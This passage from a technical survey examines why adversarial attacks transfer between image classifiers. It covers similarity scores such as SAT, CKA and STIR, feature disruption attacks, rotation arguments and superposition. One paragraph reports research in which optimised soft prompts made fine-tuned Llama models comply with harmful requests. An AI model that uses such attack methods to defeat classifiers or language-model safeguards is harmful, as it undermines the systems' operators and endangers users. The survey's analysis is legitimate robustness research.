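Hwang and colleagues compared 69 public ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, so that large gaps in accuracy would not distort the results. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs using PGD with 50 steps and a budget of 8.

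The average score over all pairs was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. This is a geometric mean, because the scores are logarithms, so the ordinary average of the transfer rates is somewhat higher. Hwang and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture but different training. The table gives the average scores, with the corresponding transfer rates in brackets.

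| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training. But changing only the training method lowered transfer between ResNet-50s from 69% to 26%, most of the way to the 15% between different architectures. The 69 classifiers also differ partly in how their developers trained them, so architecture may not account for all of the remaining drop.

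### Which design choices explained the clusters

Hwang and colleagues sorted the 69 networks into ten clusters by their scores. They also described each network by 13 design choices and trained a regression model to predict similarity from those choices. The basic type of network (for example, convolutional, transformer or fully connected) mattered most. The stem (the first layer or layers that process the pixels) mattered about as much as the normalisation, the activation function or the presence of attention.

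Some clusters contain both convolutional networks and transformers. The convolutional network ConvNeXt-T was in the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T, and both start by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. ViT-S and DeiT, which use patches of 16 by 16, shared a cluster with two fully connected networks that use the same patch size. A ViT-B with patches of 32 by 32 was in a different cluster, with several convolutional networks. ResNet-50 was in a cluster of mostly related networks.

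### Decision boundaries and internal features

PGD computes its loss from the network's output, so SAT reflects how much two networks share input gradients and decision boundaries. When an ideal attack moves an image just across A's boundary, the image fools B only if B's boundary lies nearby. The score doesn't show whether the two networks reached similar boundaries through similar features.

A network's features can change while its decision boundaries stay the same. For example, rescaling one channel and compensating in the next layer changes the features but not the outputs or input gradients, so SAT can't distinguish the altered network from the original.

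The reverse can also happen, because two heads on one backbone share all its features but may have different decision boundaries. This may be why, in the experiments on DINOv2, attacking the segmentation output harmed the classifier much less than attacking the classifier's own output did.

The scores depended little on the choice of attack. Across eight of the networks, scores from PGD correlated at 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Hwang and colleagues also tried the generator from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, which disrupts middle-layer features, and report a similar result. They could test only surrogates that had trained generators available, and they recorded only whether the target's output was wrong, not what happened inside the network.

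### Centred kernel alignment

Comparing features directly requires a way to match layers whose channels differ in order and number. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching channels by comparing relationships between images. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare networks, and Gao and colleagues used it to choose layers for their attack.

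CKA compares two networks by running the same n images through both and making a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of images. If both networks represent dogs as more like wolves than lorries, both tables will show this. The CKA score is the cosine similarity between the two tables.

Let X hold one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each activation, and let Y hold the other layer's. After subtracting each column's mean,

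CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 when the tables match up to a scaling factor, and 0 when no activation in one layer correlates with any in the other.

Reordering the channels, rotating all the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA, but scaling only one channel does. Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) on four images. If a second network has the same channels, but the first channel's activations are ten times as large, CKA between the two layers is 0.71. SAT would still be at its maximum if the next layer compensated for the difference.

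Kornblith and colleagues accept this sensitivity deliberately. They prove that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear change would generally give the same score to any two layers unless it used more images than the layers have activations, which makes it useless for wide layers. It would need more than 800,000 images for the attacked layer of VGG-16.

They used CKA and found that networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. This supports Lu and colleagues' claim that early features are widely shared. But CKA only compares how networks respond to a given set of images, not to perturbations of those images.

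### Does CKA predict transfer?

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on 20 convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models, with 14 attack settings. Their first similarity score averages CKA over all pairs of layers. It varied little, from 0.32 to 0.57, probably because it includes pairs such as an early layer and a late one. They therefore added Diagonal Box Similarity, which averages only layers at roughly the same relative depth and ranged from 0.40 to 0.75.

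Neither score was consistently related to transfer. Four kinds of correlation suggested a link for AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet, but not for ResNet or RegNet. Even the apparent link for AlexNet means little, because the success rates of attacks generated using it differed by only 7 percentage points between targets.

Klause and Bunzel used a decision tree to predict transfer from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. Compared with always predicting the average, the tree reduced the squared error by 95% to 99% for black-box attacks, which don't use the surrogate's gradients, but increased it by 15% to 34% for white-box attacks, which do. The number of layers nearly identifies each network, so the tree may have learned how vulnerable particular networks were. A tree that used only the layer counts would have tested this, but they don't report one.

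The transfer rates are also puzzling. Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the network used to compute them, but most succeeded on 92% to 94% of images when transferred. Untargeted PGD, normally a strong attack, had the lowest average transfer rate, at 46%. RegNet_X_32GF, the most accurate network in the set, seemed the easiest to fool. Klause and Bunzel describe the transfer figures as success rates, but they would make more sense as accuracy remaining after the attack. Reading them that way wouldn't change the strength of any correlation, but differences between target networks would then partly reflect their accuracy on unattacked images.

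The study is therefore only weak evidence against a link between similar features and transfer, but it does show that an average CKA score poorly predicts which networks share weaknesses. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) nevertheless recommends using CKA to choose test surrogates, with at least one similar to the target and one dissimilar. Testing a varied set is sensible, but these results give little reason to expect attacks built on the similar surrogate to transfer better.

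### Testing what two networks ignore

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, argue that CKA can't show how networks respond to changes because it only measures their activations on given images. Their measure, STIR, instead adjusts random pixels until network 1's activations nearly match those for a real photograph. It then gives both images to network 2 and uses CKA to compare the activations. A high score means that the differences between the images also have little effect on network 2's activations.

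The next table compares pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. CKA has one value per pair, while STIR depends on which network the pictures come from.

| Pair | CKA | STIR |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| Pictures from the adversarially trained network, tested on the ordinary one | 0.54 | 0.51 |
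| Pictures from the ordinary network, tested on the adversarially trained one | 0.54 | 0.41 |

The two ordinary networks look almost identical under CKA, but STIR shows large differences in their invariances. Ordinary networks shared more invariances in early layers than in later ones, while pairs with the same adversarial training were about equally similar at every depth. However, networks trained with three different adversarial methods had similarity scores of only about 0.5. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) also used reconstructed images and found that robust networks are more alike in some respects but still clearly different.

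STIR tests whether input changes that leave one network's features unchanged also leave another's unchanged, while a feature disruption attack tests whether a change that greatly disturbs one network's features also disturbs the other's. The two tests can give opposite results. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a network with constant activations would share every invariance of any other network, yet no attack could disturb its features.

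### A middle-layer attack as a probe

A feature disruption attack could add information about depth, which SAT lacks. A researcher would disrupt layer k of network A with a label-free loss, give the attacked image x′ to network B, and measure how far each layer j of B moves:

D(j) = ‖Gⱼ(x′) − Gⱼ(x)‖ / ‖Gⱼ(x)‖

where Gⱼ(x) is B's feature map at layer j. This number alone is hard to interpret, since any perturbation causes some movement. It needs a lower reference from random noise of the same size and an upper one from an attack on layer j using B's own weights:

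score(k, j) = [D_transfer(j) − D_noise(j)] / [D_own(j) − D_noise(j)]

If the transferred attack moves the features by 30% of their length, noise moves them by 10% and B's own attack moves them by 90%, the score is 20/80, or 0.25. Repeating the test for every k and j would give a table of scores for each pair of networks.

The depth at which the score first rises is the most informative part of the result. If an attack on A's seventh layer produces scores near zero in B's first four layers and 0.3 in the fifth, B seems to become sensitive to the disrupted pattern at about its fifth layer. High scores in later layers would add less information, because those layers receive the fifth layer's disturbed output.

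There is little published work of this kind. The closest is the layerwise disruption measure in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, but it records only movement towards a chosen class.

*Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) compares feature changes more directly. Its attack adds artificial fog to aerial photographs, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 together as surrogates. The paper subtracts the clean features from the attacked ones in each network and applies CKA to the differences. The table shows some results on NWPU, an aerial photograph dataset. Each cell gives the CKA between the changes in the surrogates and those in the target, followed by the success rate.

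| Target | MI-FGSM | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.44 / 72.9% | 0.65 / 89.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 / 62.7% | 0.63 / 87.5% |
| AlexNet | 0.18 / 26.9% | 0.21 / 74.6% |
| VGG-16 | 0.08 / 49.8% | 0.11 / 76.1% |

The paper concludes that the fog transfers so well because it changes features consistently across networks. The results for ResNet-101 and EfficientNet-B0 fit this explanation, but on AlexNet the success rate almost tripled while the CKA hardly changed. VGG-16 misclassified about three-quarters of the foggy images even though its features changed very differently from the surrogates'. A perturbation can evidently cause errors in two networks without changing their features in the same way, so a probe should record the pattern of the changes as well as their size.

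### Confounds and controls

A large perturbation might disturb any network, regardless of which features the network shares with the surrogate. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the feature attacks BFA and P2FA at two perturbation budgets, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three ordinary networks as targets. Lowering the budget from 16 to 4 reduced BFA's average success rate from 51.4% to 6.9% and P2FA's from 30.2% to 5.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that success at the larger budget may reflect general distortion of the image.

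Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, because PGD from the same surrogate reached only 6.2% at a budget of 16. A smaller budget also weakens an attack that exploits shared features. A probe should therefore use several budgets and compare each result with noise of the same size. Another useful control is to add the perturbation made for one image to a different image. If it does as much damage there, the networks probably share a sensitivity to some texture, and the result shows little about their features for a particular picture.

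Attack transfer also depends on the target's general fragility, so it may overstate similarity to a fragile network and understate similarity to a robust one. Hwang and colleagues found an average SAT of 3.15, or about 23% transfer, between five adversarially trained ResNet-18s. But PGD often fails on such models even when it uses their own weights, so the highest score they could reach is below 4.6 and the result may understate their similarity.

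Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack on the target's own weights. The correction is unreliable when that success rate is low. P2FA perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained one on 0.6% of images, compared with 2.0% when the attack used the target's weights. Those rates represent only 3 and 10 successes on 500 test images, yet their ratio is 30%, which looks like substantial transfer. The probe's score has the same weakness, so it should be reported with the raw movements and an estimate of its uncertainty.

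Attacking only one layer could also give a misleading result, since corresponding features may lie at different depths in different architectures. Testing every combination of k and j avoids guessing which layers match. The choice of loss matters too. LTP disturbed only a few of the 512 channels in the layer it attacked, so a probe with that loss would mostly test whether B shares those few. Attacking channels one at a time, as NAT does, would cover the layer more evenly.

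Transfer can also differ by direction. At a budget of 4, PGD perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4% of images, while perturbations from the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. SAT averages the two directions, so it doesn't show such gaps. Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the full score and a one-sided version, so direction usually matters only moderately among ordinary classifiers.

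Some surrogates may also produce perturbations that transfer well to almost any target. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) attacked a fixed target using surrogates that differed in how strongly they favoured simple patterns, and those with the strongest preference gave the most effective attacks. A surrogate's robustness predicts transfer less reliably. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found no consistent relationship between a model's rank and how well attacks from it transferred.

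The remedy is to test many networks in both roles and estimate three separate effects:

log T(A→B) = surrogate effect of A + target effect of B + remainder for the pair

where T(A→B) is the disturbance that an attack on A causes in B. The surrogate effect captures how well A's perturbations transfer in general, and the target effect captures how easily B is disturbed. Only the remainder is evidence that these two networks are unusually alike.

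## When a change in one network's features carries over to another's

Two networks can give the same output for every image and still react differently when someone alters their features directly. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why some attacks transfer and others don't. It distinguishes data-space attacks, which change the input, from representation-space attacks, which add a vector to the network's activations.

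### One function, two sets of features

Suppose network A turns an image into a list of H features, φ(x), and computes a single score from them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a list of weights. Network B has the features Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix can undo its effect. B's score is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

so the two networks agree on every possible input. That includes attacked images, so any change to the pixels harms both networks equally.

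Adding the same vector d to each network's features changes A's score by w · d and B's by (Qᵀw) · d, which equals w · (Qd). The two changes are equal for every d only if Qᵀw = w, which most matrices Q don't satisfy.

For example, suppose A has features (2, 1) and weights (1, 0), which give a score of 2. If Q is a quarter turn, B has features (1, −2) and weights (0, −1), which also give 2. Adding (−3, 0) to both networks' features lowers A's score to −1 but leaves B's at 2, because B's weight on its first feature is 0.

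Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much harm carries over when Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For a fixed length, the most harmful vector against A lies along w. The transfer ratio R is the effect on B divided by the effect on A:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation points w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so R² averages 1/H. R itself averages zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely, and its mean size is

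average of |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

With 512 features, this is 0.035. The change in B's score is typically a few per cent of the change in A's, and half the time it is in the opposite direction.

The paper describes this decline as exponential in H, but by its own formula the average falls more slowly, halving when the number of features quadruples. Only the chance of a large ratio falls exponentially. With 512 features, the chance that R is above 0.2 or below −0.2 is less than 1 in 10,000.

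### Tests on trained networks

To test the idea on real classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 images from one class and computed a single perturbation to make the surrogate networks assign all of them to another class. They added the perturbation to the pixels in some runs and to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9 in others.

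The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less well. The perturbations added to activations rarely transferred. A larger budget made them stronger against the surrogates but not against the other networks, and using up to seven surrogates didn't help either. At layer 1 the attack sometimes transferred modestly, and Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because the networks' features had diverged less there. A revised version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that activation perturbations also fail to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

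These failures can happen even if every channel in one network has an exact counterpart in the other. Training from different seeds puts channels in different orders, so channel 37 might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another. Adding the same vector to both would then change different features. Matching the channels before adding the vector would show how much of the failure comes from their order.

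Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal features can transfer between language models with closely aligned features. They optimised a soft prompt, a list of vectors fed to a model in place of words, to make the model comply with harmful requests. These prompts transferred well among 13 fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, where the versions' features for the same text had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They mostly failed between independently developed models, where the similarity was below 0.05.

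Some of those independent pairs nevertheless had CKA scores as high as 0.99. This is expected from the rotation argument, because rotating a network's features leaves CKA unchanged but can make an added vector useless.

### Feature disruption attacks change pixels

The negative result does not apply directly to feature disruption attacks. Their loss is defined on features, but they change the image, and each target computes its own features from that image. In the proof's terms, they are data-space attacks. The names make this easy to miss. For example, *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, 2019) describes an attack that alters images.

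For models that answer questions about images, Gupta and colleagues treat adversarial images as similar to representation-space attacks, because each model passes images through its own adapter before the language model receives them. But these attacks still change pixels. They can fail to carry over to another model because the two models don't compute the same function of the image, and a feature disruption attack can fail for the same reason.

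### Which feature losses survive a rotation

The two-network model can also show which feature losses depend on the surrogate's choice of axes. The following derivation, which is not in Gupta and colleagues' paper, assumes that A and B compute the same function and that B's features are Q⁻¹φ(x).

In this setting, a perturbed image harms both networks equally, whatever loss the attacker used to produce it. However, an attacker may find a different perturbation by using B as the surrogate instead of A. If the loss has the same value in both networks for every image, its gradient with respect to the pixels is also the same, so the two attacks are identical when they start from the same point.

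Suppose first that Q is a rotation. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so the distance loss has the same value in both networks:

‖Q⁻¹φ(x′) − Q⁻¹φ(x)‖ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

The cosine loss is also unchanged, with or without subtracting the mean features, because the rotation applies to the mean as well.

The standard deviation can change. The sum of squares behind it is

Σ(aᵢ − ā)² = ‖a‖² − H · ā²

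where a is the list of activations and ā is their mean. A rotation preserves ‖a‖² but generally not ā.

Suppose an attack changes A's activations from (5, 1) to (3, 3), which lowers their standard deviation from 2.8 to 0. If B's features are A's rotated by 45 degrees, the same image changes them from (2.8, 4.2) to (0, 4.2), which raises their standard deviation from 1 to 3. Both sets of features move by the same distance and both networks give the same output, but an attacker using dispersion reduction on B would look for a different perturbation.

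A list of channels to suppress also loses its meaning, because each channel of B can mix many channels of A. For a weighted sum W · φ(x), as in FIA, B needs the weights QᵀW:

(QᵀW) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = W · φ(x)

FIA makes this correction automatically if the attacker recalculates the weights on B, because the gradient of the output with respect to B's features is Qᵀ times the gradient for A. This holds for any invertible Q, up to a positive scaling factor that doesn't affect the direction of the attack. So FIA's loss, which uses the label, depends less on the choice of axes than the label-free losses do.

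For a general Q, the distance loss is preserved only within limits. The singular values of Q are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. If the largest is s₁ and the smallest is s₂, a feature change Δ in A has a length in B of

‖Δ‖ / s₁ ≤ ‖Q⁻¹Δ‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ / s₂

With s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 0.5, a change of length 8 in A could have any length from 2 to 16 in B. One perturbation could therefore cause the larger distortion in A and another the larger distortion in B. The larger change in A is certain to be the larger one in B only if it is more than s₁/s₂ times as long as the other, which here is eight times.

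| Loss | Rotation | Any invertible Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Same value | Within the limits above |
| Cosine similarity | Same value | Can change |
| Standard deviation | Can change | Can change |
| Fixed list of channels or weights | Can change | Can change |
| Weights recalculated from gradients | Same attack | Same attack |

This is a best case for transfer, since real networks also differ in the function they compute. A loss that does not change under rotation can still produce a perturbation that depends on a peculiarity of the surrogate.

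### How close real networks come to a rotation

Exact rotations are unlikely in most convolutional networks because of ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved that the only invertible linear changes made before a ReLU that the next layer can always undo are reordering the channels and multiplying each by a positive number.

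Reordering channels doesn't change the distance, cosine or standard deviation, so dispersion reduction is safer in this respect than the rotation argument suggests. But rescaling individual channels can change all three, even if the output stays the same.

Separately trained networks differ by more than the order and scale of their channels. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another, allowing only reordering and rescaling of channels at the join. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% for most of the layers where they joined the networks, but a join that allowed any linear mixing of channels worked better.

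Much of the remaining difference between networks' features is a rotation. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 and found that the best rotation aligned their features almost as well as the best unrestricted linear map. Early layers matched most closely. Nearly all the alignment appeared in the first pass through the training data, so Kapoor and colleagues attribute it mainly to the images and the architecture rather than to the networks' final solution to the task. This supports the idea that networks for different tasks could share features, although all the networks compared were classifiers.

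Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason for this in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They prove that if training always leads to the same outputs, the features at a middle layer must agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with some error. The limit on this error grows with how much the later layers stretch or compress distances. Keeping this distortion small may be hard in a classifier that is easy to attack, because a small change in its features can cause a large change in its output.

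Nelson and colleagues tried to match the features of two ResNet-18s. The average mismatch, as a fraction of the width of the feature space, was 0.382 when they could only reorder features, 0.206 with the best rotation and rescaling, and 0.175 with the best linear map. Rotation and rescaling removed almost half of the mismatch left by reordering, but a considerable amount remained.

Researchers disagree about whether individual channels also match. Kapoor and colleagues paired channels between ResNet-18s trained from different seeds, and the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across layers. After they randomly rotated one network's features, the range fell to 0.15 to 0.58. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) also found that the original channels matched better than rotated ones in smaller ResNets, but *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) questions whether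 single neurons correspond between training runs. If networks partly share the same channel axes, losses such as the standard deviation should carry over better than they would under a random rotation.

A rotation fitted to clean photographs may fit attacked ones poorly. Kapoor and colleagues found that early layers stayed aligned on images unlike the training data, but deeper layers became less aligned as the images differed more from that data.

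Aligning the surrogate's features with another network's gives more direct evidence that feature similarity affects transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to produce features more like a ResNet-18's, and attacks computed on it then transferred better. The extra training may have changed the surrogate in other ways, so the result doesn't show that alignment alone caused the improvement.

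### How networks pack their features together

Networks may recognise the same patterns but store them in different arrangements. Through superposition, a network can represent more patterns than it has activations by giving each pattern a direction in feature space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, so strengthening one pattern also changes how strongly the network detects others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cautiously suggested that superposition might help explain why attacks transfer.

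Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, developed this idea in the final version of the 2025 study that linked transfer to similar feature geometry. In its toy models, each input is evidence for one class, and the network squeezes all the inputs into a smaller number of activations. To move an example from class j to class k, the best attack changes input i in proportion to

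vᵢ · (v_k − v_j)

where vᵢ is the direction that represents input i's class. The attack can therefore alter inputs that have nothing to do with either class, simply because their directions overlap with the direction of the attack. When the network had enough activations to keep all the directions at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

The training data determined how similar the arrangements were. Each network learned its own arrangement when inputs occurred independently, but when certain inputs often occurred together, networks tended to separate them, which left fewer possible arrangements. In the smallest models, the average similarity between arrangements rose from 0.18 for independent inputs to 0.92 for the most strongly linked ones. Transfer also increased as the inputs became more strongly linked.

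Stevinson and colleagues also proved that rotating all the directions together leaves the best pixel attack unchanged, which agrees with the two-network model. But changing the overlaps between directions can affect both feature losses and label-based losses. Suppose two networks recognise the same three patterns using two activations. Both use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the first two patterns, but one uses (0.71, 0.71) for the third and the other uses (0.71, −0.71).

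If a perturbation strengthens the second and third patterns by 1 each, the features move by 1.85 in one network and 0.77 in the other. A distance loss would strongly favour this perturbation in one surrogate but not in the other, and no rotation can remove the difference. So two networks can share every pattern and still respond very differently to a feature attack.

Different packing also lowers similarity scores. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, showed that if two networks pack the same n uncorrelated patterns at random into m activations, and m is much smaller than n, their CKA is about m/n. With 5,000 patterns and 512 activations, CKA would be about 0.1. They treat this as a distortion when the aim is to identify which patterns two networks share. But the packing itself matters for predicting transfer, so a score that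 reflects it may be useful.

The evidence from real image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When that layer had two activations, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten activations, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16. Networks trained from different seeds developed similar overlaps, but the study did not measure whether attacks transferred between them.

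The pattern also disappeared in a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs. After fine-tuning, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the arrangement of its classes varied at random from run to run. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the other networks had similar arrangements because the same classes were hard for them to separate. Their main analysis covers only the layer just before the output, and they leave middle layers, where most feature disruption attacks operate, to future work.

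Superposition might also help explain why attacks made with ordinary surrogates often fail on adversarially trained models. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial training changes superposition in both toy models and ResNet-18. If adversarial training also changes which patterns overlap, a perturbation that exploits the overlaps in an ordinary network would have less effect on an adversarially trained one, even when both have the same architecture.
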